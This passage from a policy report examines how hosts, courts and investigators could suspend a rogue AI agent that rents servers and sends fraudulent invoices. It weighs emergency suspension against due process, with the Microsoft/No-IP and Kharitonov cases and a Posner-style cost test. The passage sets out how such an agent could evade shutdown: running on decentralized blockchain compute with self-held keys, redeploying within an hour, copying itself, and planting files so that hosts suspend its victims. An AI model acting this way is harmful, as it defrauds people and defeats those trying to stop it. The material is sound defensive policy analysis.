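Even a willing host may not know who the customer is. Large hosts rent servers to resellers, which divide them up and rent them out again. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* says that the network's operator may also find it hard to identify everyone in such a chain. One company that Stivala and colleagues interviewed rents all of its equipment, owns no internet addresses, and receives complaints only when its supplier forwards them. If three companies in a chain each take 48 hours to deal with a complaint, the agent has six days. The company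 at the top could disconnect the physical machine at once, but every other customer on it would also lose service.

A complaint can also reach a company that handles only a copy of the content. Akamai, for example, stores copies of other companies' web pages to deliver them faster. Its *DSA Transparency Report 2025* notes that removing content from Akamai doesn't remove it from the original server.

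### Computing networks without a company

Suspension depends on a company running the service. *The Agent Economy* proposes a system without such a company. Owners of graphics processors would register their machines on a blockchain, and agents would bid for computing time using their own wallets. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain and move money automatically, would select the machine and pay its owner. The system would therefore have no provider to close an account or receive abuse complaints.

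Hu and Fangting add that an agent on such a network could run inside a trusted execution environment and create its own keys there, so that not even the person who launched it could take them back. An agent that ran out of money would freeze, but anyone could revive it years later by sending funds to its wallet. They cite The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, as an example of how hard it is to stop a program on a blockchain. Stopping it in 2016 took a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network.

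Each physical machine still has an owner who can unplug it. But the owner may not know which agent is running there, and the network could move the job to another machine within minutes. Unplugging machines one by one would then run into the same problem as the separate court orders described at the start, with even less information about where the agent went.

It is unclear how common such networks will become. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but think researchers still have to establish which of these dangers are realistic. They also say that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". A company that runs the website where customers rent machines, or that can change the software that assigns jobs, may be able to turn an agent away.

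### What the law adds to the contract

Under the DSA, a host isn't liable for illegal material that a customer stores if it doesn't know about the material. Once it knows, it must act quickly to keep this protection. Hosts must give people a way to report illegal material, and a sufficiently detailed notice can establish that knowledge, so a host in the EU takes a legal risk if it leaves such notices unread. However, the law sets no general deadline in hours and doesn't oblige hosts to monitor their customers. Notices must concern something illegal, so they don't help against the dead translator's agent. The host must also explain a restriction to the customer, which could mean telling a rogue agent how investigators found it.

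The same duty has produced very different results on social media. According to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess notices about illegal hate speech, while TikTok took half an hour. But nearly 80 percent of the content reported to TikTok stayed online, so its quick answers may often have been refusals. Platforms removed more than 85 percent of the illegal content when expert organizations used their own reporting channels. INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) notes that trusted flagger status applies only to online platforms. A server host doesn't have to give these organizations priority, although Worldstream did act faster on their notices.

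Authorities in the EU can also order a host to act against specific illegal content. Worldstream received no such orders in 2025. It received 175 orders to hand over information, 174 of them from Dutch authorities, and answered in a median of 24 hours. Gandi, a French provider, reports in *Digital Service Act* that it answered 166 requests for information, including some from authorities in ten other countries, in a median of 7.7 hours. Both companies responded quickly, but these requests for information leave the server running.

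The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, require their foreign resellers to do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. The proposal was not final when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reports on AI training, but not the 2021 order behind the identity checks. No final rule appears to have followed.

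Under such a rule, investigators could learn who had rented a server, or at least what name the customer gave, and the part about resellers would help identify hidden customers. The rule wouldn't require a provider to suspend anyone for misuse. Because it covers only foreign customers, a provider would first have to find out which customers are foreign, and an agent with a convincing American identity might avoid the stricter checks.

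There is some evidence that checks on new customers discourage abuse. In one of *INFERMAL*'s statistical models, registrars that confirmed a customer's email address or phone number before the sale had 70 percent fewer malicious registrations than otherwise similar ones. Registrars that let programs open accounts or buy domains automatically had about five times as many as similar registrars that didn't. How quickly a registrar removed malicious domains made almost no difference to how many it attracted, perhaps because criminals can steal enough in a few hours. These are correlations, and criminals might turn to stolen identities if every registrar introduced strict checks.

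### Microsoft and No-IP

In June 2014, Microsoft went to court over malware that criminals controlled through No-IP, a service that gives a computer a fixed name even when its internet address changes. The fixed name lets people reach a computer at home, for example, but it also let infected computers find the criminals' server after it moved. Vitalwerks, the company that ran No-IP, said it would have fixed the problem if asked.

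According to Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, Microsoft applied for a temporary restraining order on June 19 without notifying No-IP. A federal court in Nevada granted it on June 26 and gave Microsoft control over the traffic to 23 No-IP domains. Microsoft had detected two related malware families more than 7.4 million times in a year. When the malware used a service of this kind, it used No-IP 93 percent of the time. Microsoft argued that security researchers had repeatedly reported the abuse and that No-IP hadn't done enough about it.

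Microsoft meant to block only the malicious names. But No-IP said that Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the billions of requests from No-IP customers and that millions of innocent users lost service. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling*, No-IP said that Microsoft had never contacted it about the malicious names, even though it had an open line to Microsoft's executives. No-IP said that it "could and would have taken immediate action" and that it scanned its network for abuse every day.

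The two companies settled by July 9. Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly been involved and blamed the outages on a technical error, but didn't say how many customers were affected. It said No-IP had taken "immediate corrective action" after seeing the evidence, which supports No-IP's claim that a request would have been enough. But Microsoft had found malware that No-IP's own scans had missed, so No-IP couldn't have solved the problem without Microsoft's help.

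Microsoft could have sent No-IP a list of the malicious names it had identified, and No-IP could have switched them off without disturbing anyone else. This could also have been faster than the seven days the court took. The main argument against it is that criminals could have created new free names as the old ones disappeared, so Microsoft would have had to keep sending lists. Microsoft also wanted to redirect the malicious traffic to its own servers to find the infected computers, and No-IP would have had to agree to that.

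Microsoft could have given No-IP a day or two to respond and gone to court if nothing happened. This would have been riskier if Microsoft had good reason to think No-IP would warn the criminals, but the settlement suggests it did not. The Dutch prosecutor can likewise send the host in Singapore the evidence, ask it to save a copy of the disk before suspending the account, and start drafting the treaty request the same day in case it refuses.

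## Acting before a court has looked: errors and safeguards

If the host in Singapore suspends the account because it finds the prosecutor's email convincing, no judge has examined the evidence. Legal delay gives the agent time to send more invoices, and much of that delay has no benefit. The FBI's part of a foreign request once took over a year because too few people worked on it, and the wait did nothing to protect innocent customers. But judges and central authorities spend some of the time on checks that a host skips when it suspends an account in a hurry.

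### What the checks protect

A suspicious program may turn out not to be rogue. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes research software that uses bitcoin to buy seedboxes, which are servers for sharing files, and copies itself onto them. A person starts the first copy, and after that only the economic settings that each copy inherits control the network. The researchers ran it against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, but a real host would see a new customer, a bitcoin payment, and files that match those on other machines, much as it would with the invented agent. An investigator would still have to find out whether the program harms anyone and whether someone is responsible for it.

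A check before blocking an address can also show who else the block would harm. Vladimir Kharitonov ran a website about electronic publishing on a server run by the American hosting company DreamHost. In December 2012, Russian access providers blocked its address because another site at the same address carried folk stories about cannabis. The block lasted about three months, and two Moscow courts rejected his complaint without considering its effect on his site. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his freedom of expression and his right to an effective remedy. No court had approved the block, nobody had warned him, and the law didn't require the telecoms regulator to check who else used the address.

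The European Information Society Institute, a Slovak nonprofit that intervened in the case, told the court that Russia was blocking more than 6.5 million internet resources in June 2017, 97 percent of them without legal justification. It also said the owner of a blocked site could abuse the system by pointing the site's domain name at the address of any other website, which Russian users then couldn't reach either. A rogue agent could similarly exploit the file fingerprints that hosts might use to recognize it. If it broke into a company's server and left a copy of its files there, a host that automatically suspended every match would shut down the victim's server.

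The host's government has its own interests. The digital-rights group Access Now points out in *What's wrong with the system for cross-border access to data* that a state can refuse a request for mutual legal assistance if the conduct isn't a crime there or if helping would interfere with a local investigation. Fraudulent invoices are a crime almost everywhere, but police in Singapore might already be watching the same server to find the agent's wallet, and a sudden suspension at a Dutch prosecutor's request could ruin their work. Countries can also disagree about whether the conduct is a crime. An agent that sold Nazi memorabilia would break French law, but the US constitution protects such sales.

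Access Now argues that a slow treaty process drives governments to workarounds that protect people less, such as sending requests straight to companies without proper authority. A process with enough staff would probably protect rights better than a slow one that investigators avoid.

### A test for suspending now

The rule for emergency pauses compared the harm that a pause prevents with its cost to an innocent customer. To see how redeployment affects the comparison, let $p$ be the chance that the target is what it seems, $h$ the harm it does per hour, $t$ the hours of harm avoided by acting now, and $w$ the cost of a wrongful suspension. The host should suspend the account now if

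$$p\,h\,t > (1-p)\,w.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.9, that the agent does $1,000 of harm an hour, and that a court would need ten days, or 240 hours, to decide. Suspending immediately would prevent $216,000 of harm on average. The chance of a mistake is one in ten, so the host should act if a mistake would cost less than $2.16 million. Few customers with a small server could lose that much in ten days.

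This assumes that the agent stays offline. If it returns in one hour, $t$ is 1 and the limit falls to $9,000. An online shop that loses $2,000 a day would lose $20,000 if it had to wait ten days for a court to restore its server, so the host should wait for the court in this case. Counting even that one hour overstates the benefit of suspending the agent early, because the agent would also lose an hour if the host suspended it after the court's decision.

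Suppose investigators have five servers and accounts suspended at once, and they are either right about all five or wrong about all five. If they are wrong, the mistake would cost $20,000 for each suspension, or $100,000 in total. The operation has a one-in-five chance of keeping the agent offline until the court decides. Otherwise, the agent is back online in an hour.

| What follows the suspension | Average hours of harm avoided | Suspend now if a mistake costs less than |
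|---|---|---|
| The agent stays offline until the court decides | 240 | $2.16 million |
| The agent returns in one hour | 1 | $9,000 |
| Coordinated action keeps it offline one time in five | 48.8 | $439,200 |

The coordinated operation passes easily, although it puts five times as much at risk and will probably fail. Quick redeployment therefore weakens the case for hurriedly suspending a single server and strengthens the case for coordinated action. Research on illegal streaming also supports coordinated action. In *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation*, Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026) conclude from earlier studies that blocking works only if it targets many sites at once and legal alternatives become cheaper and easier to find.

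Repeated suspensions also lead to more mistakes. As calculated earlier, an agent that restarts in an hour and loses each server after 30 minutes goes through 480 servers a month. If one suspension in ten hits the wrong customer, hosts would suspend about 53 innocent customers in the same month. If investigators gather better evidence and raise $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99, the limit for the agent that returns in an hour rises from $9,000 to $99,000. They lose little by spending another day on this, since a suspension would have kept the agent offline for only one hour of that day.

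The test adapts a formula for preliminary injunctions that the US appeals judge Richard Posner gave in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986). A judge grants the injunction if the plaintiff's irreparable harm without it, multiplied by the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, exceeds the defendant's irreparable harm from it, multiplied by the chance that the plaintiff will lose. Harm to third parties can count on either side, so for a rented server, $h$ includes harm to people who pay false invoices, and $w$ includes harm to other customers on the same machine. Posner didn't offer the formula as a new legal standard and acknowledged that judges usually can't quantify the factors. Some legal scholars objected to using numbers at all. An investigator is unlikely to know $p$ to the nearest tenth, but the gap between one hour and 240 is large enough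 to matter even if the other figures are rough guesses.

### Copies that a removal might prevent

A suspension may do more good than estimated here if the agent copies itself. Suppose a copy makes another every 24 hours, and a suspension permanently removes it ten days before a court would have acted. The suspension prevents 240 hours of activity by that copy and 1,080 hours by the copies it would have made in that time. The limit for $w$ rises to $11.88 million, even without counting the copies that those copies would make.

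This reply holds for a copy that can't come back. But Qu and colleagues describe agents that treat every server as disposable and carry their keys, policies and memory to the next one. If such an agent restarts in an hour, the suspension delays its next copy by that hour plus the time it needs to earn back what it lost. At the weekly surplus of $32 used earlier, an agent would need about two days to replace a prepaid balance of $10, but more than five months to replace a month's rent for a graphics processor. A single hurried suspension therefore makes more sense against an agent that has little money and is trying to multiply than against one that has plenty and is only moving.

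### Orders made without hearing the other side

Courts often act before they have heard the defendant. In *Micallef v. Malta*, a 2009 judgment quoted by ECHR Blog (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to a fair hearing covers an interim order that effectively decides a civil right, however briefly the order lasts. It accepted that in exceptional cases, where a measure works only if the court decides quickly, the court may not be able to meet every requirement immediately, but the judge must still be independent and impartial. A host that suspends a customer under its contract isn't a court, so the ruling doesn't govern its decision. But if police send hosts hundreds of informal requests, it's possible that no independent person will see any of them.

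American courts often act before hearing the defendant, as they did in the botnet cases. In *Federal Trade Commission vs. Innovative Partners, LP*, a 2026 case about health plans, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued a sealed order that froze assets and required the defendants to explain why a preliminary injunction should not follow.

That later hearing protects little if nobody turns up. In "Schedule A" cases, a brand owner sues a long list of online sellers at once and asks for a restraining order before the sellers know about the case. *New York Judge Shuts Down a SAD Scheme TRO Request*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a judge in New York refused such an order in August 2026. In a Florida case, a new judge took over after the court had granted a restraining order and preliminary injunctions, asked whether the court had jurisdiction, and found the plaintiff's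 answers inadequate. Goldman, a law professor, has long argued that errors are inevitable because these cases disregard due process. Another post on the blog, *A "But They're 'Counterfeiters'!" Argument Doesn't Clinch a SAD Scheme TRO*, reports that the federal court in New Jersey has adopted special rules for Schedule A cases, and that Judge Kness has written that the practice "should no longer be perpetuated in its present form".

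A case against a rogue agent with no known owner would have the same weakness. The court could appoint a lawyer to argue the missing customer's side within a few days of the suspension.

A new British order comes closer to what the Dutch prosecutor needs than a production order does. Under the Crime and Policing Act, a judge can require a company that allocates internet addresses to prevent access to one of them for up to 12 months. A host that gives its customers addresses could fall under this power, and a server without a working address can't send invoices. The judge must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using the address for serious crime, that the case has a specified link to Britain, such as a British victim, and that the suspension is necessary and proportionate. Nominet, which runs the .uk registry, reports in *UK Crime and Policing Act* that the act became law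 on April 29, 2026, and that the government provisionally expected the suspension powers to take effect by the end of November.

Going to court is sometimes faster than asking informally. Most domain registries and registrars are outside Britain, and the UK government says they won't act without a court order, so an order in two days is faster than an informal request that they ignore. But if a host in Singapore obeyed a British judge directly, the authorities there would have no chance to object. The order would be faster than a treaty request partly because it leaves out that check.

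### What each safeguard costs in time

Marcus and colleagues conclude that near-real-time blocking leaves no time for proper safeguards. This is convincing for those that must come before the block, such as a hearing, but several other safeguards take only minutes or can wait until the program is offline.

Choosing a narrow target takes minutes. The Strasbourg judges noted that a common tool, a reverse address lookup, could promptly have listed the websites that shared Kharitonov's address. Voorhoof, in *ECtHR* (2020), distinguishes such collateral blocking from excessive blocking, where the authorities block a whole site because of a single page or file. A host could make either mistake, by unplugging a physical computer that several customers share or by closing a company's entire account because of one program. It avoids both if it suspends only the virtual server that runs the agent.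 The overblocking in Italy and Spain came largely from targeting shared addresses, and Marcus and colleagues recommend that authorities stop blocking by address altogether.

Freezing a machine, as in the emergency protocol, takes no longer than deleting it. JIPLP's *European Court of Human Rights rules that collateral website blocking violates freedom* (2020) describes a related case, *Pendov v. Bulgaria*, in which police investigating a copyright offense seized a server that also ran its owner's website. The court found a violation because the site could only partly function. The police could have copied the disk to keep the evidence and returned the server.

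Automatic expiry doesn't delay the suspension either, and like emergency pauses, it reduces the loss from a mistake. If the suspension lapses after three days instead of ten, the online shop loses $6,000 instead of $20,000. The smaller loss is below the $9,000 limit, so the host could act at once even against an agent that returns in an hour. Investigators must go back to a judge within the three days, or the agent regains its old server, though that is of little use to an agent that has already moved. Without an expiry date, a measure can outlast its purpose. In *Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020), the authorities kept a whole website blocked even after its owner had removed the prohibited material.

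A review after the suspension also adds to the investigators' work without slowing them down. Advance notice is a much greater obstacle. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which set out how British courts will handle the new suspension orders, normally give anyone affected at least two business days to respond. If the police serve notice on a Friday, the hearing can take place on Tuesday at the earliest, and a rogue agent that reads the notice can move to another server within the hour. The judge may therefore decide without the other side present if its presence or a delay would defeat the order's purpose. In return, the applicant must state that the application discloses everything material to the decision, presumably including any evidence that the program might be someone's experiment.

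Authorities can keep a public record without delaying a suspension if they publish the entry afterwards. The Russian regulator had a website where Kharitonov could confirm that his address was on the list, but the site didn't give the reasons or explain how to appeal. He never obtained the decision, even in court. Publishing the reasons too soon could warn an agent's other copies. British rules allow a judge to keep an order secret for a time, and here the secrecy could end when the suspension lapses or a court extends it. Each entry could give the address, the requester, the reasons and the way to appeal, but leave out the traces that investigators are still using to find copies.

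Compensation is the hardest safeguard to make fast. Access Now (2020) reports that the Strasbourg court ordered Russia to pay Kharitonov €12,000 more than seven years after the block had ended. In American courts, a plaintiff must normally post a bond before getting a preliminary injunction, as the distributor in Posner's case did for $5 million. But the opposing supplier filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction, and Posner recognized that money from the bond might come too late to save it. A bond also takes time to arrange. A standing promise of compensation from the requesting state would avoid that delay.

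Who pays for mistakes also affects how often people make them. Marcus and colleagues argue that broadcasters are quick to demand blocks because other companies bear the costs, and propose making broadcasters liable for overblocking. A requester who never pays for mistakes can treat $w$ as zero in the test, so any suspicion seems enough to justify acting. If Microsoft had known it would owe money to every No-IP customer it knocked offline, it might have called No-IP first.
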